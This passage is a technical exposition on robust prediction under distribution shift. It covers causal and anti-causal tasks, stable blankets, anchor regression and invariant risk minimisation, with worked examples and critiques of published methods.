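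Suppose the sign of $X_2$ flips in a new environment, perhaps because a laboratory reports its scale in reverse. The mean of the sum in sick patients becomes $1 - 4 = -3$, and the ERM classifier's accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3/\sqrt5) \approx 9.0\%$. A classifier that uses $X_1$ alone stays at 84.1% in both environments. If $X_2$ stopped responding to the disease instead of reversing, the ERM classifier's accuracy would be 67.3%.

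With labels from the new environment, ERM would learn a weight of $-4$ on $X_2$ and return to 98.7%. Without them, the safe course is to drop $X_2$, which requires knowing that its equation is the unstable one. Unlabelled data do not show which equation changed. The marginal distribution of $X_2$ is the same before and after the flip, and only its correlation with $X_1$ changes, from 0.63 to $-0.63$. A flip in $X_1$ would produce exactly the same unlabelled data, but the best prediction for every patient would be the opposite.

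In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on text. In one version they inserted words that agreed with the label in 70% of the examples in one training environment, 90% in another and none in the test data. Other versions created the shortcut through a hidden common cause or through biased sampling. They compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises reliance on relations that differ between training environments. ERM was less accurate on the test data in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points.

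The researchers classified two of the three datasets as causal tasks, such as predicting from a review's text whether readers found it helpful. The test texts in both still contained shortcuts that did not cause the label. A task classified as causal can therefore include usable features that are not causes.

### Independent mechanisms and the value of unlabelled data

These cases all depend on the assumption that the structural equations can change separately. Schölkopf and colleagues base this assumption on the principle of independent mechanisms. Under this principle, the distribution of a cause also carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. In their example, gene splicing, the basic splicing machinery may be much the same in different species, although the genomes it works on differ.

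The principle fails in the reverse direction. In the symptom example, the distribution of the scores and the probability of sickness given a score both depend on $\pi$, so a change in one is evidence of a change in the other.

Schölkopf and colleagues find independence plausible for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it". It is less likely to hold for labels that institutions produce. For example, a state with many smokers may also pay for more diabetes screening, so the equations for the cause and the label would change together.

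Semi-supervised learning adds unlabelled examples to a labelled training set, which improves the estimate of $p(x)$. The principle implies that $p(x)$ carries no information about $p(y \mid x)$ in the causal setting, so the unlabelled examples should not help there. They can help in the anti-causal setting, because unlabelled values of $X_2$ form two clusters and the best boundary lies between them.

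Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against others' published results. For 26 classification datasets, they looked at self-training, in which a model labels new examples itself and then learns from them. Self-training did not significantly reduce errors on the three causal datasets, but it helped on several of the anti-causal or confounded ones. For regression, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal datasets ($p = 0.0156$) but showed no significant benefit on nine causal ones ($p = 0.6523$).

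The evidence fits the prediction but is limited. Seven improvements out of seven give the smallest p-value this test can produce with seven datasets, and a null result on nine datasets does not show that the benefit is zero. The researchers also sorted the datasets by their own judgement, although for regression they did so before the analysis.

Wu and colleagues later derived rates from the argument. Let $m$ be the number of labelled training examples, $n$ the number of unlabelled examples from the new environment, $k$ the number of values the features can take and $k'$ the number of labels. Under log loss, the excess loss shrinks in proportion to the following quantities.

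| Setting | What changes | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | nothing, or the causes only | $k/m$ |
| Causal | label equation | does not go to zero |
| Anti-causal | nothing | $(k'+1)/(m+n)$ |
| Anti-causal | label frequencies only | $1/n + k'/(m+n)$ |
| Anti-causal | effect equation only | $k'/n + 1/(m+n)$ |
| Anti-causal | both | $(k'+1)/n$ |

In the anti-causal rows, the model has one parameter for the label frequencies and one for each label's effect distribution. It uses both datasets to learn the parameters that stayed the same, and only the new data to learn those that changed.

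ERM on the training data does not achieve the anti-causal rates, because it ignores the unlabelled examples. Those rates are for a Bayesian predictor that knows the causal direction and the form of each distribution. The results also assume that the unlabelled data identify the parameters, but in many models they do so only up to a swap of the labels. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, such a swap would reduce accuracy from 98.7% to 1.3%.

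### Causes and effects in the same model

When the features include both causes and effects of the label, $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same if the distribution of the causes changes, but not if the equation that generates the effects changes. If the environment alters that equation, the environment and the label both influence each effect. The effect is then a collider, so conditioning on it makes the label depend on the environment.

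*Semi-Generative Modelling* uses this structure to get some value from unlabelled data even though the causes have shifted. It models the label and the effects together, given the causes:

$$p(y, x_E \mid x_C) = p(y \mid x_C)\,p(x_E \mid y)$$

Summing over $y$ gives a model that predicts the effects from the causes, which one can fit to unlabelled examples from the new environment. Each unlabelled pair of causes and effects then provides information about both equations. The method assumes that the causes influence the effects only through the label, which would rule out smoking as a direct cause of high blood pressure.

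On an artificial lung cancer dataset, with smoking and genetics as causes and coughing and fatigue as effects, adding 256 unlabelled examples to eight labelled ones reduced the method's error rate from 23.2% to 20.8%. Results on real protein measurements were mixed. On the easier of two datasets, the method beat its competitors with four labelled examples but lost to some of them with 16, possibly because another protein affected several of the variables, violating the assumption.

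### When the shortcut is itself a cause

Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) show in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* that stopping a medical model from using a shortcut can make it less robust when the shortcut causes the disease. Researchers often try to stop models from using age or body weight because they consider these shortcuts. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Age affects both heart disease and the ECG, and heart disease also affects the ECG.

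If 10% of younger patients and 50% of older ones are sick, the right threshold for the symptom score $X_1$ is 1.10 for the young and 0 for the old. A model given each patient's age can learn both thresholds, and they stay correct when the clinic's share of older patients grows. A model without age has to use a compromise threshold that depends on the mix of ages in the training data. Blaas and colleagues prove more generally that $p(y \mid x, \text{age})$ is stable under a shift in age, while $p(y \mid x)$ need not be. Their result also covers the case where age changes the ECG directly. If nobody recorded age, the shift is in an unobserved cause.

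The advice changes when the shortcut and the disease are related only through a hidden common cause and the strength of that relation varies. Then $p(y \mid x)$ is not stable, and neither is the version that also conditions on the shortcut. In simulations, either could do better than the other, and a method that made the model's representation independent of the shortcut was slightly more robust than the plain predictor.

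Including age helped only slightly on real data. Blaas and colleagues trained a neural network on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ECGs, and raised the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age as an input gave slight gains for some diagnoses and did not reduce the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the model ranks patients. The theory requires the rate of disease at each age to stay constant. It roughly did here because they created the shift by sampling patients according to age, but it could differ between two real hospitals.

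### Counterfactual invariance

Age is a separate column in a table, so an analyst can add or remove it. In text and images, a shortcut is part of the input itself. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider an attribute $Z$ that affects the input but should not affect the prediction, such as a review's sentiment when the task is to predict whether readers find it helpful. Write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

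$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Nobody observes the same review written with two different sentiments, so this condition is impossible to check directly. Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data where $Z$ is recorded:

- *Anti-causal task:* $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label.
- *Causal task, where $Y$ and $Z$ share a hidden cause:* $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ overall.
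- *Causal task, where the sample was selected on $Y$ and $Z$:* $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label, provided that the relation between $Y$ and $Z$ is purely spurious.

The two symptom scores show why an anti-causal task needs the conditional version. Let $X_2$ be the unwanted attribute. The sound predictor, $X_1$, correlates with $X_2$ because both reflect the disease, but the correlation disappears among patients with the same diagnosis. A penalty on the overall correlation would push the model to discard $X_1$.

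In a causal task with a hidden common cause, conditioning on the label introduces a spurious correlation. A review's helpfulness, the label, depends on the usable part of its text and on a hidden cause that also affects sentiment, so helpfulness is a collider between the two. The usable text is independent of sentiment overall but correlates with it among equally helpful reviews.

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews with BERT, a pre-trained language model. In the causal task, the model predicted helpfulness from the text. Positive sentiment went with helpfulness, and negative sentiment with unhelpfulness, in 30% of the training examples. When that share rose to 80% in the test data, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. The model with the penalty on overall dependence was the most robust. In the anti-causal task, where the model predicted whether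 the product had a "Clothing" tag, the conditional penalty worked best. Penalising overall dependence in this task made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than weak regularisation did.

The same pattern appeared in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The task is anti-causal because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label. They often used words such as "not" for contradictions, so models can use negation to predict the label. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, while the overall penalty did not improve it.

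The theory also guarantees that, in an anti-causal task, the best invariant predictor in the training data is also the best invariant predictor in a new environment, provided that the causal graph and label frequencies stay the same and only the non-causal association between $Y$ and $Z$ changes. Causal tasks need further assumptions. A predictor that is not invariant may still do better in every environment. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews that really are more helpful, and full invariance to sentiment discards that information.

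Because analysts do not always know or record $Z$, Wang and Veitch derive similar conditions that use the environment instead. They discuss a model that screened retina photographs for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting, camera quality and the use of eye drops varied. The task is anti-causal, so the model's representation should have the same distribution in every clinic among patients with the same diagnosis. The overall distribution can differ between clinics, since some may see more disease.

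### Are image labels causes or effects?

Choosing between these conditions requires knowing the causal direction, and researchers disagree about it for image classification. Schölkopf and colleagues treat digit recognition as anti-causal, because the writer's intention produces the image. Arjovsky and colleagues argue the opposite through a dialogue between two fictional students. One student argues that in most supervised learning, people look at the image and then assign the label, so the image causes the label. Using several annotators brings the label close to a deterministic function of the image. On this view, $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in every environment that shares the annotation process, which would explain why ERM works so well on such tasks. The students accept biopsy results as an exception.

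As with the photographs of skin lesions, the causal direction depends on how the label was produced, so both views can be right. If the label for a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is the digit the writer meant, the probability of a 7 depends on how often people write 7s in that kind of document, so label shift changes it. If the label is what annotators say they see, the probability is the share of annotators who would read the scrawl as a 7, which doesn't depend on how common 7s are unless the annotators use context. The distinction hardly matters for a clearly written digit, because under Bayes' rule a change in how common 7s are barely affects a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

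ERM can still learn shortcuts on the causal view. An annotator may label a cow by its shape alone, but if every cow in the training data stands on grass, the data are consistent with either shape or grass determining the label, which is the overlap problem again. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that with too few examples or too small a model, ERM tends to learn whichever pattern is simpler, which may be the grass. On the causal view, the remedies are more varied images and a more capable model. On the anti-causal view, one should also correct for changes in class frequencies and check whether the same objects still produce the same kind of image.

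Data from a single environment may not show whether a problem is causal or anti-causal. *When few labeled target data suffice* notes that in its linear model, the causal and anti-causal versions fit the data from one environment equally well. We then have to decide from knowledge of how the labels arose, which can be a matter of judgement. Grunenwald and colleagues treat news classification as causal, because an article's content determines its topic, and film classification as anti-causal, because a film's genre shapes its plot description. But news classification could also be called anti-causal, because a sports reporter chooses words to suit a topic that was settled before the article was written.

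## When to keep effects of the label: stable blankets and the size of the shift

Using only the label's direct causes protects a predictor from changes in how the label produces its effects, but makes it less accurate where those effects would have stayed reliable. Whether to use the effects as well depends on which equations can change and by how much.

The model with one cause and one effect makes the trade-off easy to calculate, in the version by Pfister and colleagues where each environment shifts the effect by a fixed amount $I$:

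$$Y := X_1 + U_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + I + U_2$$

Here $X_1$ and the noise terms have mean zero and variance 1. If the only training environment has $I = 0$, ERM gives the cause and the effect each a weight of one half, as before.

### The worst-case argument for using only causes

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of environments that the predictor might face. The minimax predictor is the one whose error in its own worst environment is lowest:

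$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; \sup_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; E_e\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states the standard result for linear structural causal models. If $\mathcal{E}$ contains every possible intervention on the features, the minimax predictor gives the causal features their causal coefficients and all other features zero weight.

In the example, the causal predictor $f(X) = X_1$ differs from the label by $U_Y$, so its expected squared error is 1 under any intervention on the features. One possible intervention replaces $X_2$ with noise unrelated to the label. Only $X_1$ then carries information about $Y$, so no predictor can have an error below 1. Every predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least 1, and the causal predictor achieves this minimum.

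The argument needs four assumptions:

- *The label equation does not change.* Otherwise the causal predictor's error can grow too.
- *The features include all of the label's causes.* If one is missing, a change in its distribution can alter the relation between the label and the remaining causes.
- *The other features can change without limit.* The second step needs an environment that destroys the effect's information, or a series of environments that shift the effect further and further.
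- *The analyst knows the causal function wherever new data may lie.* Training data that cover only part of the range leave the rest to extrapolation.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, relax some of these assumptions. They allow non-linear functions and hidden causes that the features share with the label, provided the label's noise enters additively. A single environment that cuts the link between the features and the hidden causes is enough to make the causal function minimax. For linear models, shifts of unlimited size in every direction are also enough. A disturbed effect fits this framework if we treat $U_Y$ as a hidden cause of both $X_2$ and $Y$, which we can do because $X_2$ depends on $U_Y$ through the label.

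The parents are only one example of an invariant feature set. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that for any such set $S$, the predictor $E[Y \mid X_S]$ is minimax over all environments that preserve the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$. We can use data from several training environments to test whether they share that distribution, but we have to assume that a new environment will share it. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee about unseen environments is possible without an assumption of this type. Their theorem also does not determine which invariant set to use, because each set's predictor is minimax over a different collection of environments.

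### Building a stable blanket

Some effects of the label are safe to add to its parents, and the stable blanket of Pfister and colleagues includes them. Its definition assumes a graph without loops or hidden variables, and disturbances that never act directly on the label. The definition excludes every child of the label that an environment disturbs directly, along with all descendants of those children. The stable blanket is the smallest set of remaining features that, once known, makes the other remaining features uninformative about the label.

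Suppose that smoking causes diabetes, which raises both blood pressure and cholesterol. Salt intake also affects blood pressure, and saturated fat affects cholesterol. Doctors prescribe tablets to patients based on their blood pressure reading. Each hospital uses a different brand of blood pressure monitor, so the environment acts on the reading.

1. The Markov blanket contains smoking, the blood pressure reading, cholesterol, salt and saturated fat. The tablets add nothing once the reading is known.
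2. The monitors disturb the reading, so discard it. Discard the tablets as well, because a prescription is evidence about the reading and its relation to diabetes also depends on the monitor.
3. Smoking, cholesterol, salt and saturated fat remain. Salt was useful only for interpreting the blood pressure reading, so it drops out.
4. The stable blanket is smoking, cholesterol and saturated fat.

Pfister and colleagues prove that the result always consists of the parents, the children that survive the second step, and those children's other parents, called spouses. Disturbing a parent or a spouse does not remove any features. For example, suppose people near one hospital eat more saturated fat. Fat intake is one of the features, and the relation between cholesterol and diabetes at a given fat intake stays the same.

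The stable blanket equals the Markov blanket if no environment disturbs anything, because the second step then discards nothing. If the environments disturb every feature, that step discards all the children and only the parents remain.

Among all feature sets with an invariant conditional mean, the stable blanket has the lowest squared error averaged over the environments. It also never does worse than the parents alone in any single environment that the assumptions allow, because it predicts the correct conditional mean from the parents and possibly more. To see the size of the gain, add a second effect, $X_s := Y + U_s$, which no environment disturbs and whose noise also has variance 1. After training with $I = 0$, the errors in an environment with $I = c$ are:

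| Features | Set | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | parents | $1$ |
| $X_1, X_s$ | stable blanket | $1/2$ |
| $X_1, X_s, X_2$ | Markov blanket | $1/3 + c^2/9$ |

The Markov blanket is best when $|c|$ is below about 1.22 and the stable blanket is best above that, so the parents alone are never best.

When a method removes an unstable equation mathematically instead of dropping features, using the whole stable set can give a higher worst-case error than using one of its subsets. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows this and gives a graphical condition under which the whole set is optimal.

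### How large a shift justifies dropping an effect

With the single effect $X_2$, the ERM predictor misses the label by $(U_Y - U_2 - I)/2$. When $I = c$, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c^2}{4}$$

The causal predictor's error is 1, so ERM does better until $|c|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. ERM's error is 0.75 at $c = 1$ and 2.75 at $c = 3$.

The break-even point has a simple general form. If the label's noise has variance $a$ and the effect's noise has variance $b$, ERM's error is

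$$\frac{ab}{a+b} + \frac{a^2c^2}{(a+b)^2},$$

which is below $a$ exactly when $c^2 < a + b$. The square root of $a + b$ is the standard deviation of the effect among training examples with the same value of the cause. ERM therefore wins as long as the shift is smaller than one standard deviation of this ordinary variation. If blood pressure readings had a standard deviation of 15 points among people with the same causes of diabetes, a monitor would have to be off by more than 15 points before dropping the reading helped, at least in a linear model like this one.

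A precise effect has a lower break-even point than a noisy one. With $a = 1$, the break-even point is 1.05 when $b = 1/9$ and 3.16 when $b = 9$. The precise effect reduces the error more when nothing shifts, but ERM also gives it more weight, so a given shift increases the error more.

All this assumes that the effect equation changed. If instead the label equation becomes $Y := X_1 + c + U_Y$ and the effect equation stays the same, ERM's error is again $1/2 + c^2/4$, because the effect shifts with the label and ERM's predictor captures half of that shift. The causal predictor misses the shift entirely, so its error is $1 + c^2$, which is higher than ERM's at every value of $c$.

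As with the two symptom scores, unlabelled data cannot show which equation changed. But an analyst who knows that only the effect equation changed can do better than dropping the effect. They can estimate $c$ by averaging $X_2 - X_1$ over unlabelled data from the new environment, then subtract that estimate from $X_2$, which brings ERM's error back to about one half. If the label equation had changed instead, this correction would raise the error to about $1/2 + c^2$.

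### Compromises for shifts of limited size

A predictor can also keep the effect but give it less weight. With weight $w$ on the effect and $1 - w$ on the cause, the error at shift $c$ is $(1-w)^2 + w^2(1 + c^2)$. If the analyst knows that $|c|$ will not exceed some bound $C$, the weight with the lowest worst-case error is

$$w = \frac{1}{2 + C^2}, \qquad \text{with a worst-case error of} \quad \frac{1+C^2}{2+C^2}$$

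| Largest shift $C$ | ERM's worst error | Best weight on the effect | Worst error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 6.75 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The last column stays below 1 for every finite $C$, so in this model the causal predictor is minimax only if the shifts are unbounded. Its disadvantage is small once $C$ reaches about 3.

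Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, finds such compromises from data. It requires an anchor $A$, a variable in the training data that none of the other variables influence, such as the hospital or the year. New examples do not need to include it. The method splits the prediction error into the part that is a linear function of the anchor and the remainder, then gives the first part a weight of $\gamma$:

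$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; E\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big]$$

Here $P_A$ is the linear projection onto the anchor and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity map. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises errors that differ systematically between environments more heavily. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models, this objective equals the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor caused in the training data, and up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large.

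With two equally common training environments, $I = 1$ and $I = -1$, anchor regression gives the effect a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$. To prepare for shifts of up to 3, an analyst would set $\gamma = 9$, which gives the weight of 1/11 (0.09) in the table.

The guarantee covers larger shifts than those in the training data, but only in the same directions. If $I$ is 0 throughout training, the penalty changes nothing and the effect keeps its weight of one half for any $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ can also increase the weight on the effect. If the two environments shift the label equation by $+1$ and $-1$, with $I = 0$ in both, that weight is $(1+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, which approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows. This is sensible because the effect moves with the label and the cause does not.

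Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with a feature that causes the label and also shares a hidden cause $H$ with it. The anchor takes the values $1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, and all noise terms, including $H$, have variance 1:

$$X := A + H + U_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + U_Y$$

The causal coefficient is 1, least squares gives 1.67, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives 1.29. If a new environment replaces $A$ with a constant 1.8, their expected squared errors are 5.00, 4.66 and 4.28, respectively. Least squares has a lower error than the causal coefficient for shifts of up to 2, and anchor regression has a lower error than the causal coefficient for shifts of up to about 3.5.

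This example has no stable blanket, which Xiang notes can happen in models with hidden variables. If $X$ is not a feature, the disturbance reaches the label through $X$. Including $X$ makes the disturbance and $H$ dependent, because $X$ is a collider between them. A method that requires an invariant feature set therefore finds none, while anchor regression still finds a useful compromise.

Christiansen and colleagues treat the same choice more generally. The analyst specifies a set of possible interventions and looks for the function with the lowest worst-case error over that set. They prove that if a function does at least as well as the causal function by this measure, the mean squared difference between the two functions' predictions is at most four times the variance of the label's noise under every intervention in the set.

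They also show that the chosen function's worst-case error is no higher than the causal function's if the actual interventions all belong to the set the analyst specified, but can be higher if some lie outside it. In the model with one cause and one effect, a predictor designed for shifts of up to $C$ still beats the causal predictor on somewhat larger shifts, as long as the actual shift size $c$ satisfies $c^2 < 2 + 2C^2$. With $C = 2$, it does better for shifts of up to about 3.16.

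### Methods that treat the whole Markov blanket as invariant

Several recent methods select the label's Markov blanket for prediction in new environments, on the grounds that its relation to the label is invariant. Yin, Wang and colleagues apply this idea to images in *Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*. Their method learns latent variables that could have generated the images, uses independence tests to find the label's Markov blanket among them, and trains a classifier on that blanket. They represent the environment by a variable $U$ and argue that the blanket blocks every path between $U$ and the label.

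The label's distribution given its Markov blanket is invariant only if the graph has no arrow from $U$ to the label or to any of its children. If $U$ affects a child, that child is a collider, and conditioning on it makes the label depend on $U$. Arrows from $U$ to the label's parents and spouses don't break this invariance. An earlier workshop paper by Yin, Wang and colleagues, *Causal Markov Blanket Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, acknowledges that its graph leaves out any influence of the environment on the blanket. Under that restriction, the Markov blanket and the stable blanket are the same set, so the invariance is assumed rather than shown.

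The later paper's results support keeping some effects of the label. One test used coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours predict the label differently in the training and test data. Test accuracy was 10.3% with ERM, 69.8% with the latent variables the method identified as parents of the label, and 74.1% with those it identified as the label's Markov blanket.

The high accuracy suggests that the method mostly left colour out and found something closer to the stable blanket. In the usual construction of this benchmark, the colour depends on the label, so colour is a child of the label, and its equation changes between environments. A classifier that used the true Markov blanket would rely on colour and fail much as ERM does. These figures therefore do not show that the true blanket is invariant.

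*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) assumes that the Markov blanket is invariant. In its opening example, the label has several causes and no effects, so the blanket contains only the label's parents. The data also include many proxies for the causes, and their relation to the causes changes sign in the new environment. A model restricted to the blanket had a root mean squared error of 1.02, compared with 10.03 for a model that compressed all the features. This supports excluding unstable proxies, but the example has no effects of the label, so it cannot show whether effects are safe to keep. The paper also lists label shift among the changes the method should handle. When the blanket contains effects, however, label shift normally changes the label's distribution given the blanket, which contradicts the invariance assumption.

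In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to Markov blanket methods, calling the assumption that the equations of the label and its children stay fixed "clearly restrictive". They propose learning separate representations of the label's parents, children and spouses. A model can then use labelled data from several environments and unlabelled data from the new one to update the equations that changed.

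With $n$ latent variables, their theory requires at least $2n + 1$ training environments, plus one for each link in the network that connects the latent variables and the label. Four latent variables would require more than nine environments, whereas PACS, a common image benchmark, has only four, including the one held out for testing.

### Choosing features when the graph is unknown

In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) look for a safe set of features without knowing the graph or which variables the new environment disturbs. Their introductory example uses three blood measurements in mice, where $X_1$ affects $X_2$ and $X_2$ affects $X_3$. The task is to predict $X_2$ in mice that have received a drug, using labelled data from untreated mice only. In untreated mice, $X_3$ predicts $X_2$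 more accurately than $X_1$ does, so ordinary feature selection picks $X_3$, alone or with $X_1$. But the drug acts on $X_1$ and $X_3$. It leaves the relation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ unchanged but can change the relation between $X_3$ and $X_2$ by any amount, so the error of a predictor that uses $X_3$ has no upper bound, even with unlimited training data.

They divide the gap between a predictor and the best possible one in the new environment into two parts. Transfer bias arises because the relation between the chosen features and the label has changed. Incomplete-information bias arises because the predictor leaves out useful features. In the model with one cause and one effect, ERM on both features has a squared transfer bias of $c^2/4$ and no incomplete-information bias. A predictor that uses only the cause has no transfer bias, but its incomplete-information bias has a mean square of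 one half. These two values are equal at $|c| = \sqrt{2}$, the break-even point found above.

The method aims for zero transfer bias. It ranks feature sets by their error in the training environments, then goes down the list until an automatic theorem prover can show that a set separates the label from the change of environment. If no set passes, the method makes no prediction. The proofs assume that the change does not act directly on the label, and that every independence involving the label in the training environments also holds in the new one.

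In the mouse example, a second external variable can supply the evidence. Suppose the untreated mice differ in age, and age correlates with $X_2$ overall but not among mice with the same $X_1$. Suppose also that age gives no further information about $X_3$ once $X_2$ is known. Since blood measurements do not affect age, these patterns imply that $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and $X_2$ causes $X_3$. The drug can then influence $X_2$ only through $X_1$, so $X_1$ is a safe feature. Checking only for invariance across the training environments could give the wrong answer, because the distribution of $X_2$ given both $X_1$ and $X_3$ is the same at every age, yet the drug changes it.

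Magliacane and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated systems of three variables. It gave an answer in 121 of them, and in those cases it predicted more accurately than ordinary feature selection with random forests when the disturbances were large. When the new environment closely resembled the training data, the method had no benefit and seemed to do slightly worse, which is consistent with the break-even calculation.

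The method abstained in 170 of 1,000 tasks on real measurements from mice with single genes disabled, and performed about as well as the baseline in the rest. The independence tests had little data because there were only about ten mice per disabled gene. Computation also limited the implementation to about seven variables on a laptop.

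## Training on several environments: pooled data against enforced invariance

The break-even shift of 1.41 in the model with one cause and one effect applies when nothing disturbs the effect during training. If the training data come from several environments that disturb the effect, ERM relies on the effect less, even though it ignores which environment each example came from. Other methods use this information to look for a predictor whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

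### What pooling does to the weights

Take the same model, $Y := X_1 + U_Y$ and $X_2 := Y + I + U_2$, with unit noise variances. If the shift $I$ averages zero across the training environments and has variance $V$, it acts as extra noise in the effect, and ERM's pooled predictor is

$$f(X) = \frac{1+V}{2+V}\,X_1 + \frac{1}{2+V}\,X_2$$

In a new environment with $I = c$, the predictor misses the label by

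$$Y - f(X) = \frac{(1+V)\,U_Y - U_2 - c}{2+V}, \qquad \text{with expected squared error} \quad \frac{(1+V)^2 + 1 + c^2}{(2+V)^2}$$

The cause alone has an error of 1, so ERM does better when $(1+V)^2 + 1 + c^2 < (2+V)^2$. The right-hand side equals $(1+V)^2 + 2(1+V) + 1$, which leaves

$$c^2 < 2(1+V)$$

| $V$ | Weight on cause | Weight on effect | Error at $c=0$ | Error at $c=3$ | Break-even shift |
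|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 4.69 |

Varied training data make the predictor much safer under shift, but less accurate when nothing shifts. With two equally sized training environments, $I = s$ and $I = -s$, we get $V = s^2$, and the break-even shift is always more than $1.41s$. Pooled ERM therefore has lower error than a predictor using only the cause on any shift up to 41% larger than those in training. Its weight on the effect, $1/(2+s^2)$, is also the minimax weight for shifts of up to $s$, so in this model pooling minimises the worst-case error over those shifts without any special method.

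Pfister and colleagues prove a general version for linear models without loops. They consider two training environments with random, independent disturbances centred on zero. Each disturbance acts directly on exactly one variable, never the label, and its effects along different paths do not cancel. As the variance of the disturbances grows without limit, the least-squares weight on every feature outside the stable blanket goes to zero.

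Pooled training still relies on effects that no environment disturbs. When we add $X_s$, the undisturbed effect from the stable-blanket example, the weights on $X_1$, $X_s$ and $X_2$ are in the ratio $1 : 1 : 1/(1+V)$. At $V = 10$ they are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, so the pooled predictor approaches the one that uses the stable blanket, not the one that uses the parents alone.

The limit depends on the strength of the disturbances. At $V = 1$, with one effect, no amount of data brings the effect's weight below one third. Pfister and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing stability when the test disturbances may be stronger than those in training. Their method, stabilised regression, fits a model to every subset of features and scores each subset on how well it predicts and how little the fit changes between environments. It then averages the models that pass a threshold on each score.

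### Is variety enough?

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) argue that large differences between training environments explain why ERM sometimes outperforms methods designed for new environments. In one simulation, the environments differed in the noise variance of the effect. ERM came closer to the causal predictor with thirty environments (variances from 1 to 30) than with three (variances of 1, 2 and 3).

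However, the pooled weight on the effect depends on the average noise variance, which is 15.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. With a label noise variance of 1, the weight is about 0.06 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Thirty identical environments with a variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06. Differences between environments change the ERM solution when they add noise to the pooled relation, as differences in $I$ do, but here a noisier effect in identical environments would have lowered the weight just as much.

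Zheng and Teng also offer a theorem. Take $E$ training environments with noise-free labels, and let $\alpha$ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between any two of them. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of environments in which a predictor is far from the true labelling function is at most

$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \log 2}{\log(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}, \qquad \text{provided that} \quad \alpha \le \log\frac{E-1}{2}$$

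A larger $\alpha$ lowers this bound, which Zheng and Teng interpret as a benefit of distribution shift. But $\alpha$ is only an upper limit, and environments that hardly differ also satisfy a high limit. The theorem also claims the bound for any predictor, which can't be right, because a predictor chosen without looking at the data could be wrong in every environment. In Fano's inequality, a standard result with a very similar expression, the first two terms give a lower limit on the error, not an upper one. The result of Pfister and colleagues supports the argument better, because the disturbances do grow there.

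### Invariant risk minimisation

Stabilised regression searches over subsets of columns, which makes little sense when the features are pixels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, instead learns a representation $\Phi(X)$ and a classifier $w$ that turns it into a prediction. With $R_e$ for the risk in environment $e$, the objective has two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

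The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the representation. Under squared or log loss, this means that $E[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ is the same across environments at every value of $\Phi(X)$ they share. Among the pairs of representation and classifier that satisfy the constraint, the outer minimisation selects the one with the lowest total risk.

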